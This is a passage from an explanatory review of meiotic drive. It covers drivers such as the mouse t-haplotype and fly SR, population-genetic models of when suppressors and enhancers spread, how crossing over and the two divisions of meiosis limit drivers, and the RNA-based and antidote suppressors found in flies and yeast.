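The mice on Great Gull Island, off New York, had no t-haplotype until researchers released carrier males near the centre in 1956 and 1957. By 1966 it had spread across almost the whole island, but samples from 1969, 1970 and 1972 contained none. Bennett took this as support for the simulations. The experiment ended in 1974, when pet-shop mice escaped into the population. The island was a single case, and the samples could not show whether chance or some disadvantage of the carriers had removed the t-haplotype.

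Surveys also provide evidence against chance as the main explanation. According to Carroll and colleagues, the t-haplotype is most common in populations of fewer than 60 mice and averages about 3% in larger ones. If loss from small groups were the main cause, the t-haplotype should be rarer in small populations than in large ones, unless the large populations consist of small groups that hardly mix. The pattern fits multiple mating better, since multiple mating became more frequent in the barn as the population grew denser. It also fits stronger competition between males.

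### Drivers on the X chromosome

A male fruit fly has one X and one Y chromosome, and the offspring that receive the Y are sons. An X chromosome that destroys the sperm carrying the Y therefore gets into all his offspring, which are all daughters. *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a woodland fly of western North America, has a driver of this kind called SR, and males that carry it have no fertile sons.

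If such a driver did no other harm, it would become about 1.28 times as common each generation while rare. It reaches twice as many of a male's young as an ordinary X, but most X chromosomes are in females, where it has no advantage. As males become scarcer, each can father more young, but this helps males with the driver as much as those without it, so the driver keeps spreading. If every X chromosome carried the driver, all males would father only daughters, and the next generation would have no males to fertilise its eggs. An X-linked driver can therefore eliminate its population without making any individual fly less healthy, a danger Gershenson noted in 1928.

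*Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) reviews laboratory experiments in which SR swept rapidly through populations of *D. pseudoobscura*, skewed their sex ratios and caused extinctions. Populations were less likely to die out when females mated with several males, because SR males transfer fewer sperm and do badly in sperm competition. In another experiment, females that evolved alongside SR males soon began to mate more often, an evolutionary response that Manser and colleagues looked for in mice but did not find.

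In the wild, SR is most common near the border between the United States and Mexico, where its frequency reaches at most about 30%. It becomes rarer further north and is absent from Canada, and this pattern has hardly changed in 80 years. Females mate with more males in the north, where SR is rare. But in a model based on these flies, the difference in mating could not hold SR at a stable frequency without some further disadvantage to SR.

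SR's spread may also be limited by its harm to females with two copies. Price and colleagues report that these females produced fewer than half as many offspring as other females, while a single copy had no significant effect. Earlier studies had given conflicting results, but the later experiment controlled more carefully for genetic background. More females carry two copies as SR becomes more common, so this disadvantage, together with multiple mating, could keep SR well short of fixation. Nobody knows why northern females mate more often. The difference is partly genetic, and temperature had no effect on it in laboratory tests.

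## Why selection favours genes that restore fairness

Multiple mating and ill health keep many drivers rare, but neither changes how a heterozygote passes on its chromosomes. A suppressor does, by making transmission fairer. Population geneticists have used mathematical models to work out when selection favours suppressors. The models have a driver at one locus and a modifier at another. The modifier is an allele that either reduces the driver's transmission share (a suppressor) or increases it (an enhancer).

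According to Thomson and Feldman (1976), in *Population genetics of modifiers of meiotic drive*, Prout, Bundgaard and Bryant published the first formal model of this kind in 1973. Work over the next few years showed that selection can also favour genes that enhance drive, which made Mendel's first law harder to explain.

### Modifiers that spread by increasing drive

Hartl (1975), in *Modifier theory and meiotic drive*, studied rare genes that modify drivers which, like many t-haplotypes, kill organisms with two copies. Suppressors always became more common, even if only partly effective. Enhancers became more common if they were linked tightly enough to the driver, and disappeared if the linkage was loose.

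Veller derived his model's equations for suppressors, but they also give the approximate boundary for enhancers. When a driver, D, that harms only organisms with two copies is at equilibrium, its frequency is p = δ/s, where s is the fitness that DD organisms lose. An enhancer, E, raises the drive strength from δ to δ′ in its carriers. Their gametes contain D more often than other gametes do, so E and D come to occur together more often than expected by chance.

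This association has a cost for E. An organism that inherits D from one parent has a chance p of inheriting another D from the other parent and losing s, which is an average loss of ps. But the association also gives E a share of D's extra transmission. An allele right beside D gets all of it, an allele on another chromosome gets none, and in general the share is 1 − 2r. E therefore spreads if

(1 − 2r)δ′ > ps.

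At equilibrium ps equals δ, so the condition becomes r < (δ′ − δ)/(2δ′). An enhancer that doubles the drive strength from 0.05 to 0.10 can spread if its recombination fraction with D is below about 0.25, a range that may include much of D's chromosome. On any other chromosome r is 1/2, which is always above the limit, so selection removes every enhancer there.

Liberman (1976), in *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, asked whether fair transmission would last in a model where two alleles persist at a locus because heterozygotes are the fittest. He found that fair transmission was never stable against modifiers with a recombination fraction between 0 and 1/2. Úbeda and Haig (2005), in *On the Evolutionary Stability of Mendelian Segregation*, give the intuitive reason. A linked modifier that favours one of the alleles tends to end up in the same gametes as that allele and shares its advantage.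 Selection can therefore favour a bias towards either allele.

### Eshel's theorem and Crow's explanation

In 1985 the mathematical biologist Ilan Eshel showed that the result is different for unlinked loci. In his model, an unlinked modifier that has just appeared always becomes more common if it reduces drive and rarer if it increases drive. Fair transmission is therefore stable against every unlinked modifier. Veller notes that Leigh, in 1971, and Thomson and Feldman had already obtained similar results.

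An unlinked modifier reaches half of its carrier's gametes whichever allele it favours at the other locus, so it can gain only if the offspring that inherit it are fitter. Suppose again that A1A2 heterozygotes are the fittest. When two of them mate, half of their young are heterozygous if meiosis is fair. If a modifier causes both parents to pass A1 to 75% of their gametes, only 37.5% of the young are heterozygous, and the young are less fit on average. Eshel assumed that a modifier has the same effect in males and females. Úbeda and Haig showed that his conclusion can fail without that assumption.

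Crow used this theory in *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact* to explain how fair ratios survive in spite of drivers. SD has many modifiers that change its strength, so selection has variation to act on. If unlinked modifiers that make transmission fairer always spread, and most of the genome is unlinked to any particular driver, drivers should eventually lose their advantage. The argument depends on free recombination, and *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I* points out that it does not apply inside the inversions that hold the parts of SD and the t-haplotype together. Those inversions contain only a small minority of the genome's genes, so selection still favours fair transmission at most loci.

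Eshel's reasoning also applies to genes that act from outside the parent in which drive occurs. In many animals, the female completes meiosis only after a sperm has entered the egg, so the sperm might influence which of her chromosomes stay in the egg. This might allow a driver's copies in sperm to help its copies get into eggs. In two of the best-studied cases of female drive in mice, the strength of drive seems to depend on the sperm's genotype, although early embryo deaths could also explain the pattern.

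Brandvain and Coop (2015), in *Sperm should evolve to make female meiosis fair*, modelled such drivers and found that they spread less easily than ordinary ones. When a sperm that carries D helps another D into the egg, the resulting DD embryo suffers the full harm from D. An ordinary driver that harms only organisms with two copies can invade however great the harm. If the driver works only in eggs fertilised by sperm that carry it, it can invade only if s is less than about (2m − 1)/(4m), which is one-sixth when m is 0.75. Such a sperm-dependent driver cannot invade if a single copy does any harm. In the models where D already existed and a separate allele in sperm changed its strength, selection favoured that allele only if it reduced drive, even when the two loci were tightly linked. Like the genes of an unlinked suppressor, a sperm's genes depend on the health of the embryo they enter.

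### How an unlinked suppressor gains

Eshel's theorem predicts the direction of selection, but a rare allele can still disappear by chance, and how often this happens depends on the strength of selection. Veller calculated the chance of loss for a single new suppressor, M. In his model, organisms mate at random, D is at its equilibrium frequency, and M appears by mutation in one organism. M's only effect is to make transmission fair in Dd organisms that carry it.

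In the earlier example, s is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and p is therefore 0.5. A Dd parent without M passes D to 52.5% of its young, and one with M passes it to 50%. Half of all organisms are Dd, so suppression lowers the proportion of gametes with M that also carry D by half of 2.5 percentage points, from 50% to 48.75%. M and D now occur together less often than they would by chance, which is called negative linkage disequilibrium.

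Offspring that inherit M are slightly fitter as a result. Inheriting D costs an organism 5% of its fitness on average, because half of the organisms that inherit it from one parent also inherit it from the other and lose a tenth. Reducing the chance of inheriting D by 0.0125 therefore raises average fitness by 0.0125 × 0.05, or 0.000625. In general, the gain from one generation of suppression is the proportion of heterozygotes, multiplied by the reduction in D's transmission and by the average cost of inheriting D:

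2p(1 − p) × δ/2 × ps = p²(1 − p)δs.

The association also builds up over time. M and D are on different chromosomes, so each meiosis destroys half of the existing association, while suppression adds another 1.25 points. The shortfall of D among M's gametes grows from 1.25 points to about 1.9 and then 2.2, and approaches 2.5. This doubles the advantage of a single generation, so M's total advantage is about

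2p²(1 − p)δs,

which is 0.00125 in the example. At that rate an established suppressor takes about 550 generations to double in frequency while it is rare.

A new allele avoids chance loss with a probability of about twice its advantage, according to a standard approximation that J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. For M this is 0.0025, the one chance in 400 given earlier. A mutation with no effect has one chance in 20,000 of reaching fixation in a population of 10,000. Veller checked the formula by simulating populations of that size. He introduced one copy of M in each run and stopped when M disappeared, D disappeared or M exceeded 99%. The simulations agreed well with the formula, especially when drive was strong relative to selection.

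Because p is δ/s, the advantage can also be written as 2δ³(1 − p)/s. A more harmful driver may therefore produce weaker selection for a suppressor, because it is rarer. If s were 0.2 instead of 0.1, D would settle at a frequency of 0.25 and M's advantage would be 0.00094, about a quarter less. More important for Crow's argument, the advantage is roughly proportional to the cube of the drive strength, so unlinked suppressors have very little effect on weak drivers.

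If δ is 0.01, for example, a heterozygote passes D to 50.5% of its young. With an s of 0.1, an unlinked suppressor then has an advantage of only 0.000018, and in a population of 10,000 whether it spread would depend almost entirely on chance. A geneticist would need roughly 40,000 offspring to distinguish this ratio from a fair one. Crow's argument is therefore better at explaining why strong drivers are scarce than why the ratios are exact. Some ratios that appear fair may be slightly skewed by weak drivers.

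If M spreads, D loses its extra transmission but still lowers its carriers' fitness. Selection then makes D rarer, and M loses its advantage. The two may sometimes persist together. Thomson and Feldman found up to three equilibria at which both alleles remained at both loci.

### Why a linked suppressor usually does better

The fate of a suppressor, M, at D's own locus or right beside it depends heavily on which chromosome it first appears on. With probability p, that chromosome carries D. M then stays with D, which is still harmful but no longer drives, so selection almost certainly removes both.

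With probability 1 − p it appears on a chromosome that carries d. An ordinary d has a health advantage over D, because it is never in a DD organism, but at equilibrium D's extra transmission exactly cancels this advantage. A chromosome with both d and M keeps the health advantage and passes through every heterozygote fairly. All its carriers have a fitness of 1, while the population average is 1 − p²s, so its advantage is about p²s. In the example this is 0.025, and the chance of establishment is about 0.05. Averaged over both starting positions, the chance is

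(1 − p) × 2p²s,

or about 0.025. A new suppressor beside the driver is therefore ten times as likely to succeed as one on another chromosome.

Dividing the unlinked suppressor's chance, 4p²(1 − p)δs, by this average gives a ratio of 2δ. The driver's harm to the organism therefore makes no difference to the ratio, and strong drive favours the unlinked suppressor. Veller points out that this is surprising, because biologists usually describe unlinked genes as losing only through that harm, and linked genes as losing mainly because the driver excludes them from gametes. On that view, unlinked suppressors should do relatively better when the driver is more harmful and relatively worse when it drives more strongly.

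An unlinked suppressor has to create an association with d, and that association is proportional to δ. A tightly linked suppressor is completely associated with d from the start, because it is on the same chromosome. Both then gain in proportion to s, so s cancels out of the ratio.

A tightly linked suppressor and an unlinked one have equal chances of establishment when δ is 0.5, the highest average possible for a driver that works in only one sex. For most known drivers, therefore, the tightly linked suppressor has at least as good a chance. Suppressors at loci further along the chromosome have intermediate chances. Unless linkage is very tight, the chance of establishment is about 2p²(1 − p)sδ/r, where r is the recombination fraction. In the example, this is 0.0125 when r is 0.1 and 0.005 when r is 0.25.

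Linkage is very tight if crossing over is unlikely to separate M from d before M is safe from loss by chance. In the example, M is safe once there are about 20 copies, which takes about 20 generations, so r must be well below 0.05. A driver in the middle of a chromosome has genes this tightly linked to it on both sides, rather than on only one side as at the tip. Veller therefore predicts that suppressors will appear sooner for drivers in the middle, other things being equal. But the same nearby genes can also produce enhancers, so this prediction does not establish where drivers should be common.

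### Where suppressors should come from

Unlinked loci have the weaker selection but are usually far more numerous. Veller compares the two effects for a genome with n pairs of equally long chromosomes and no crossing over. For every linked locus there are n − 1 unlinked ones, each with 2δ times the chance of producing a successful suppressor. Most successful suppressors are then unlinked if 2δ(n − 1) is greater than 1, or

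n > 1 + 1/(2δ).

When δ is 0.05, the two sources are equally likely with 11 chromosome pairs, and unlinked suppressors are more likely only with 12 or more. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other numbers of chromosomes.

| Pairs of chromosomes | Share of loci that are unlinked | Share of successful suppressors that are unlinked, δ = 0.05 | Share of successful suppressors that are unlinked, δ = 0.25 |
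|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 23% | 60% |
| 11 | 91% | 50% | 83% |
| 20 | 95% | 66% | 90% |
| 40 | 98% | 80% | 95% |

A house mouse has 20 pairs of chromosomes. Against a weak driver, the 95% of its genome that is unlinked to the driver would supply only about two-thirds of the successful suppressors, and the linked 5% would supply the rest. With a δ of 0.5, every locus would have the same chance of supplying one, so each part of the genome would contribute in proportion to its size.

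Crossing over reduces the number of chromosomes needed, because many loci on the driver's chromosome are then only loosely linked to the driver and lose most of their advantage. The number needed is higher when chromosomes differ in size. If one of ten chromosomes contained half the genome and the other nine shared the rest equally, two random loci would share a chromosome 28% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten were the same size.

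The number of loci also affects how long a driver goes unopposed. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, a given locus mutates to a suppressor in one gamete in a million. If each new suppressor has the one in 400 chance of success from the example, a single unlinked locus would produce a successful one about once in 20,000 generations, and a hundred such loci would do so about once in 200.

On this evidence, Veller largely supports the common view. If suppression does not itself reduce fitness, a few chromosomes are usually enough for most suppressors to come from the majority of the genome, which is unlinked to the driver, especially when drive is strong. Species with few chromosomes may instead rely on the loci linked to the driver, which he calls "the party, not the parliament", to suppress weak drivers.

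Linked loci do little to suppress a driver on the X chromosome. In a male, every gene on the driving X gains when the Y is excluded, so a suppressor on that X would only prevent its own extra transmission. The Y has few genes that could become suppressors, because it has lost most of its genes in many species and is absent in some. Suppression must then come from the other chromosomes.

### When suppression is costly

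A suppressor may harm its carriers in some other way, for example by disrupting a gene's normal function, and Veller notes that biologists have found such harmful effects in several drive systems. If M reduces the fitness of its carriers by c, its net advantage is its original advantage minus c. Even a small reduction in fitness matters for an unlinked suppressor because its original advantage is so small.

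In the example, a tightly linked suppressor on a d chromosome has an advantage of 0.025 and an unlinked one has an advantage of 0.00125. If c is above 0.025, no suppressor can spread. If c is between the two values, only linked suppressors can spread, however many loci the rest of the genome contains. If c is below 0.00125, both kinds can spread, but c reduces the unlinked suppressor's advantage by a larger proportion.

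If a suppressor reduces fitness by 0.001, for example, its chance of establishment falls from 0.0025 to 0.0005 when it is unlinked to the driver, but only from 0.025 to 0.024 on average when it is tightly linked. Without crossing over, unlinked suppressors would then predominate only in species with more than 49 pairs of chromosomes, compared with 11 when suppressors don't reduce fitness. A reduction this small, which would be very hard to measure in a wild animal, can therefore determine which part of the genome suppresses a driver.

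If the suppressor M removes only half of the excess transmission, its chance of becoming established falls by about half whether it is linked or unlinked, so the ratio between the two chances remains about 2δ.

### How far the model applies

Veller assumes that every locus is equally likely to mutate into a suppressor, but the actual odds depend on how the driver works. Some suppressors produce small RNAs that match the driver's sequence and silence it. Veller argues that such suppressors will often arise at the driver's own locus, where a matching sequence already exists. However, a copy of the driver can land elsewhere. Presgraves and colleagues describe a case in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, where a duplicate of the X-linked driver *Dox* was inserted into another chromosome and now suppresses the original.

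Other mechanisms make linked suppressors less likely. Some drivers bias female meiosis through the centromere, the part of a chromosome that the cell's fibres attach to and pull. A limited set of proteins makes this attachment, and a change in one of them could suppress a driver on any chromosome. The gene for that protein will usually be on a different chromosome from the driver, because there are several chromosomes. Most suppressors would then arise in the unlinked majority of the genome, but at only a handful of loci.

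The model also assumes that D stays at a stable frequency until a suppressor appears. This is reasonable for several well-known drivers that mainly harm organisms with two copies. Presgraves and colleagues report that about 6% of maize lines carry Ab10, which reduces seed production and pollen viability in plants with two copies. Veller repeated the calculation for a driver that persists because heterozygotes are the fittest, and again found a ratio of 2δ.

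A driver that does its full harm in a single copy keeps spreading towards fixation, so a suppressor has to appear and become common before the driver is fixed. After that, no heterozygotes are left and selection no longer favours the suppressor. Veller's formulas do not include this time limit. They also follow only one driver and one suppressor, whereas many drivers may arise in a genome over its history.

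## Rules of meiosis that make cheating harder

A suppressor usually works against one driver, so each new driver may need a new suppressor. Some features of meiosis weaken whole classes of drivers, whatever proteins or RNAs the drivers use. Crossing over can separate the parts of a driver, and the two divisions of meiosis make it harder for a gene to harm only its rivals. It is less certain whether either feature evolved for that reason.

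### Separating a killer from its protected target

In a male with a two-part driver like SD on one chromosome and a sensitive target on the other, only sperm that inherit the protected target work. If the recombination fraction between the killer and the target is r, a fraction r of these sperm lack the killer, so the killer's transmission share is

m = 1 − r.

This is 0.95 when r is 0.05 and 0.75 when r is 0.25. When the loci are unlinked it is 0.5, so the killer still ruins half the sperm but gains nothing by it. The protected target, meanwhile, reaches all the offspring whatever r is. It therefore becomes more common, and the killer has fewer and fewer sensitive chromosomes to destroy. (Male fruit flies have no crossing over, so the parts of SD can separate only in females.)

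*Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive* (Haig and Grafen, 1991) showed that selection favours genes that increase crossing over between the parts of a two-part driver. Such a gene on another chromosome benefits in the same way as a suppressor, because it weakens drive and fewer of its carriers' descendants inherit the driver. Unlike a suppressor, it does not have to match the driver's molecular mechanism, and it can also break up other two-part drivers in the same region.

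Crossing over can separate a killer from its target, but an inversion locks them together. *Games in Tetrads* (Haig, 2010) describes a race in which unlinked genes must break up the driver before an inversion occurs. Crossing over also offers little protection against single-gene drivers such as *wtf*.

The genes that control crossing over can evolve fast enough to take part in such a race. In mice and humans, the gene *PRDM9* helps determine where crossing over occurs, and it has changed so quickly that the human and chimpanzee versions now direct crossing over to different sites. This does not show that drivers caused the change. A driver that goes to fixation favours extra crossing over only briefly, so Haig and Grafen's argument holds only if new drivers keep arising or old ones persist at intermediate frequencies. Most species also need at least one crossover in each pair of chromosomes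 to separate the pair correctly, so crossing over would probably exist even without drivers.

### Why two divisions make the rival harder to find

In a simpler meiosis, a Dd cell would divide once, without first copying its chromosomes. One gamete would get D and the other d, so if D killed the neighbouring gamete, it would always kill one carrying d. Biologists call such an allele a sister killer.

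In real meiosis, the cell copies its chromosomes first, so it distributes two copies of D and two of d over two divisions. If D and d separate at the first division, the second division produces pairs of cells with the same allele. If they separate only at the second, each D cell is paired with a d cell. The textbook Frozen Evolution explains that a sister killer therefore risks destroying its own copy whether it acts after the first division or the second.

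Haig worked out how large that risk is. He calls two cells sisters if they separated at the second division and cousins if they separated at the first, so each of the four products of meiosis has one sister and two cousins. The odds depend on the number of crossovers, n, between the locus and the centromere. The chance that D and d separate only at the second division is

F = ⅔ × [1 − (−½)ⁿ].

A cell's sister then carries the same allele with probability 1 − F, and each cousin does so with probability F/2.

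| Crossovers between locus and centromere | D and d separate at the second division | Sister carries the same allele | A given cousin carries the same allele |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | always | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 38% |
| Many | about 67% | 33% | 33% |

A driver right beside the centromere could attack cousins without ever hitting its own copy, and one that always had exactly one crossover between itself and the centromere could safely attack sisters. The rival is hardest to locate when F is two-thirds, because a sister and a cousin are then equally likely to carry D. Haig had earlier put the safest value of F at one-half.

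This uncertainty limits a driver. Suppose that D makes a plant spore attack its sister. If the sister carries d, the D spore gains 0.6 units of fitness and its sister loses 0.8. If both carry D, they attack each other and each loses 1. If F is the chance that the sister carries d, D spreads while rare only if 0.6F is greater than 1 − F, so F must be above 0.625. When F is two-thirds, D spreads slowly, but it would fail if the gain from a successful attack were 0.4. At that value of F, the gain from attacking a d sister must be more than half the loss from attacking a D sister. The requirement is stricter once spores from many different meioses have mixed, because a random neighbour then carries D about half the time and the gain must exceed the full loss.

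Some fungi have a more direct safeguard. *Neurospora tetrasperma* always packages two nuclei that separated at the first division into each spore. A killer near the centromere is therefore present in every spore, leaving none without it to kill. *Podospora anserina* pairs nuclei that separated at the second division, which gives the same result for loci whose alleles usually separate then. Haig cites Turner and Perkins's suggestion that these pairings may have evolved to neutralise drivers.

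The uncertainty about sisters and cousins protects only against drivers that target cells by position. SD, the t-haplotype and the *wtf* genes affect sperm or spores according to what those cells contain, so which cells are sisters doesn't matter. In female meiosis, position can even help a driver, because it determines which cell becomes the egg. Ab10 in maize and a driver on mouse chromosome 1 both increase crossing over between themselves and the centromere. This makes separation more common at the second division, which is when both of them drive.

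Having two divisions may also protect some drivers from suppression. Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, modelled killers that act between the first division and the second. Suppose an unlinked suppressor, M, can silence the killer, D, only inside its own cell. In an organism with one copy of each, D and M enter the same cell after the first division in half of meioses, and nothing dies. In the other half, D can kill the neighbouring cell, which contains M. In the model, a suppressor that blocks both poison and antidote can never spread against such a killer, but one that blocks only the poison can spread under some conditions. Nobody has confirmed a driver of this kind, partly because experiments often cannot distinguish killing between the divisions from killing after them.

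It is also uncertain whether sister killers explain why meiosis has two divisions. Butcher (1994), in *Hypothetical sisterkiller*, objected that sister killers could have caused the change from one division to two only under narrower conditions than Haig had suggested. *A meiotic mystery*, a review of how chromosomes separate, offers a mechanical alternative. Crossovers can hold the maternal and paternal chromosomes together only if the two copies of each chromosome also stick to each other, which happens only if the cell has just copied its DNA. On that account, the cell needs a second division because it has doubled its chromosomes, and any protection against sister killers is a by-product.

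### The veil of ignorance

Several biologists have compared fair meiosis to a thought experiment in political philosophy. John Rawls and John Harsanyi each imagined someone choosing between possible societies from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member they would become. Rawls argued that this person would choose the society in which the worst-off member does best. Harsanyi assumed that the person had an equal chance of becoming anyone, and concluded that they would choose the society with the highest average welfare.

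Okasha worked out the comparison in detail, treating the two alleles of an Aa organism as the members of society. Suppose the organism could leave either two successful gametes, one with A and one with a, or three that all carry a. The organism does better with three, but A "prefers" two, in the sense Okasha defines, because it then gets one copy instead of none. If meiosis is fair, only the number of gametes can vary. Each allele then gets, on average, one copy from two gametes and one and a half from three, so both do best when the organism leaves as many gametes as possible.

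Okasha considers Harsanyi's version the better match, because selection favours the allele with the highest average number of copies and gives no special weight to the worst outcome. He thinks the argument works better for genes than for people. Critics object that Harsanyi needs a way to compare one person's welfare with another's, and a reason to judge a gamble by its average result. For genes, fitness is a count of copies, so it is easy to compare. Selection in a large population also follows the average, as long as each organism's luck in meiosis is independent of the others'.

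The comparison also fails in other ways. The biologist Mark Ridley, who developed it in a book in 2000, thought that crossing over was the closest counterpart to the veil, because it stops genes from forming reliable alliances with particular neighbours. Okasha disagrees because crossing over creates uncertainty about which other genes will be present, which has no role in the philosophers' argument. Rawls's and Harsanyi's choosers do not know who they themselves will be. *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation* (2013) keeps the metaphor but separates ignorance of one's role or reward from ignorance of relatedness. Haig's uncertainty about sisters and cousins is ignorance of relatedness.

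The veil also fails to explain why meiosis makes a separate random choice for each gamete. An Aa organism could instead toss a single coin and put the same allele into all its gametes. Each allele's expected share would still be half of the total, so both would still gain only from a larger total. Okasha says he does not know why separate tosses evolved instead.

Martens (2013), in *Randomization and the alignment of biological interests*, argues that the lottery does not need to be fair, provided that the alleles cannot influence the result. If allele *A* always entered 70% of the gametes, it would average 1.4 copies in two gametes and 2.1 in three, while allele *a* would average 0.6 and 0.9. Both would still benefit from a larger number of gametes. This is a good objection to treating fairness as the source of the common interest. But under a fixed bias, unlike in a fair lottery, the favoured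 allele can replace the other one even if it makes the organism somewhat less healthy.

The veil describes what follows once meiosis is fair. It does not establish that the rest of the genome will keep it fair.

### When unlinked genes favour unfair meiosis

Eshel's theorem, which predicts that selection on unlinked genes will restore fairness, assumes that a modifier changes transmission equally in males and females. Úbeda and Haig reviewed the known drivers outside the sex chromosomes and found none that was equally strong in both sexes. They therefore modeled modifiers that affect sperm and eggs differently, and fair meiosis was no longer stable.

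Their result concerns loci where heterozygotes are the fittest. In one case, A1A2 organisms have a fitness of 1.8, while A1A1 and A2A2 homozygotes have a fitness of 0.8. The table shows what happens when two heterozygotes mate under different rules of transmission.

| Sperm with A1 | Eggs with A1 | Offspring that are heterozygotes | Mean fitness of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.3 |
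| 75% | 75% | 37.5% | 1.175 |
| 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 1.425 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.8 |

Opposite biases in the two sexes make the offspring fitter, unlike an equal bias in both. If all sperm carry A1 and all eggs carry A2, every offspring is a heterozygote, and mean fitness rises from 1.3 to 1.8. Úbeda and Haig call this all-and-none segregation. Although it is total drive in both sexes, selection on unlinked genes favours it.

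When they introduced an unlinked modifier for this scheme at a frequency of 0.5%, it completely replaced the allele for fair meiosis. The same happened when they reversed the scheme, with A2 in the sperm and A1 in the eggs. Once all-and-none segregation was established, no other unlinked modifier could invade. They also tested many intermediate schemes, and each could be invaded by some other scheme.

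Selection at unlinked loci therefore favours alleles that make their carriers' offspring fitter, whether or not they make transmission fair. When a driver harms the organism, such alleles usually restore fair transmission, but they can abolish it when heterozygotes are the fittest.

It need not be good for the population either. In the example of the spores that attack their sisters, a Dd parent's four spores lose an average of 0.1 each when sisters carry different alleles and 0.5 when they carry the same one. An unlinked gene therefore does better if sisters differ, so selection favours genes that shift crossing over to raise F. But this also makes D more common. If F rises from two-thirds to 1, D's equilibrium frequency goes from 12.5% to 75%, and the average loss across all the spores in the population grows from about 0.07 to 0.6.

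At least 57 species of flowering plants, in seven genera, reproduce by all-and-none segregation. Some evening primroses (*Oenothera*) have two sets of chromosomes, one of which passes only through the eggs and the other only through the pollen. These plants show that the scheme can work, but not that it evolved as Úbeda and Haig propose. Charlesworth suggested in 1979 that it arose in plants that fertilise themselves, where a bias in one sex does no harm at first and selection then favours the opposite bias in the other sex. Most of the species fertilise themselves but have relatives that don't, so their breeding habits fit either account.

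Úbeda and Haig offer several reasons why the scheme is so rare, mainly that selection for it is very weak at first. If a male puts A1 into all his sperm but mates with an ordinary female, half of the offspring are still heterozygotes, just as under fair meiosis. The modifier gains only when two of its carriers mate, which hardly ever happens while it is rare. The modifier must also bias sperm and eggs in opposite directions, and when homozygotes are almost as fit as heterozygotes, the two biases have to match almost exactly.

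If a heterozygote's fitness depends on which parent supplied which allele, selection is much stronger and a bias in one sex is enough. Genomic imprinting, in which a gene's activity depends on the parent it came from, can cause this dependence. But such loci may be uncommon, because in the simplest form of imprinting, where one parent's copy is silent, selection cannot maintain both alleles.

A species that adopted the scheme might not last. Chromosomes that never pass through sperm can accumulate mutations that harm male function much more than they improve female function, and the reverse can happen to chromosomes that never pass through eggs. Self-fertilisation reduces this danger because each set of chromosomes then depends on one plant performing both functions well. This may be why most known cases are in self-fertilising plants.

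The model also leaves out the direct harm drivers do in males, where they usually destroy sperm. When females mate with several partners, an unlinked gene that keeps male meiosis fair has an advantage simply because its carriers keep all their sperm.

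## How suppressors stop a driver

SD, the t-haplotype and the *wtf* genes all work despite crossing over and the two divisions of meiosis, so stopping them usually requires a suppressor. Geneticists know the molecular details of only a few suppressors. Some destroy the driver's RNA and others neutralise its poison. A chromosome can also lose the sequence that a driver targets, and changes in the proteins that move chromosomes could stop a driver that relies on them.

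### Silencing the driver's RNA

The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* has a driver called *Dox* (distorter on the X), which prevents sperm with a Y chromosome from packing their DNA properly. Most males still have as many sons as daughters, because *Nmy* (not much yang), a gene on the third chromosome, silences *Dox*. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I* located *Nmy* by studying flies in which it had stopped working. At 18 °C, up to 93% of the affected males' offspring were daughters, but at 25 °C only about 60% were.

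*Nmy* is an altered copy of *Dox*. When a cell copies a gene into RNA, it cuts stretches called introns out of the RNA. *Nmy* lacks the three introns of *Dox*, so it evidently arose when a cell copied *Dox* RNA back into DNA and inserted the result into another chromosome. A stretch of 345 DNA letters within the copy was later duplicated in the opposite direction. The two repeats in *Nmy* RNA can therefore pair with each other, folding the RNA into a double-stranded hairpin.

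An enzyme called Dicer-2 cuts the hairpin into pieces about 21 letters long. These guide another protein, Argonaute 2, to any RNA with a matching sequence, which it then cuts. The pieces from *Nmy* match *Dox*, so Argonaute 2 destroys *Dox* RNA. Insects also use this process, called RNA interference, against viruses. The hairpin seems essential. Two chromosomes in the mapping study differed only by a pair of deletions that removed one of the repeats, and only the chromosome with both repeats suppressed *Dox*.

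*A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II* (Tao, Araripe and colleagues, 2007) reports that one working copy of *Nmy* was enough to give a male a normal sex ratio. *Nmy* must therefore protect Y-carrying sperm whether or not they inherit it. If it protected only the sperm that inherited it, half of the Y-carrying sperm would still fail and two-thirds of the offspring would be daughters.

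*Dox* belongs to a family of similar genes. Presgraves and colleagues count five in *D. simulans*, 12 in each of its two closest relatives and none in other species. Each of the three species has two hairpin genes that appear to silence different members of the family. In *D. simulans*, the second is *Tmy* (too much yin).

In *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs* (2023), Vedanayagam, Herbette and colleagues deleted *Nmy* and *Tmy* separately. Without *Nmy*, RNA from *Dox* and its relative *MDox* increased, and males had almost only daughters. Without *Tmy*, RNA from two other relatives, *PDox1* and *PDox2*, increased, and males were sterile. The researchers then replaced the X chromosome with X chromosomes from wild strains that lacked some of these genes.

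| X chromosome | Missing genes | Males without *Nmy* | Males without *Tmy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory strain | None | Almost all offspring are daughters | Sterile |
| Wild strain MD15 | *Dox* and *MDox* | Equal sex ratio | Sterile |
| Wild strain NS40 | *Dox* and *PDox2* | Equal sex ratio | Mostly fertile, equal sex ratio |

Losing a suppressor was therefore harmful only if the X chromosome carried the genes that it silences.

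Maize may have a similar defence against Ab10. One of Ab10's two motor proteins comes from a cluster of eight copies of the gene *Kindr*, according to *Mechanisms, Machinery, and Dynamics of Chromosome Segregation in Zea mays*. Defective copies known as pseudo-*Kindr* may silence the working ones through small RNAs.

### An antidote without the poison

The fission yeast driver *wtf13* encodes both a poison and its antidote. Bravo Núñez and colleagues looked for a related gene that produced only an antidote and found one, *wtf18-2*, in laboratory stocks. It probably arose when the end of *wtf13* was copied over the end of an ordinary gene, *wtf18*.

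The researchers first put *wtf13* and *wtf18-2* at the same locus on partner chromosomes. On its own, *wtf13* had been inherited by 97% of the surviving spores, but opposite *wtf18-2* it was transmitted fairly and fertility was normal. Every spore in this cross inherits one of the two genes and therefore has an antidote, so the cross does not test whether *wtf18-2* can protect spores that lack it.

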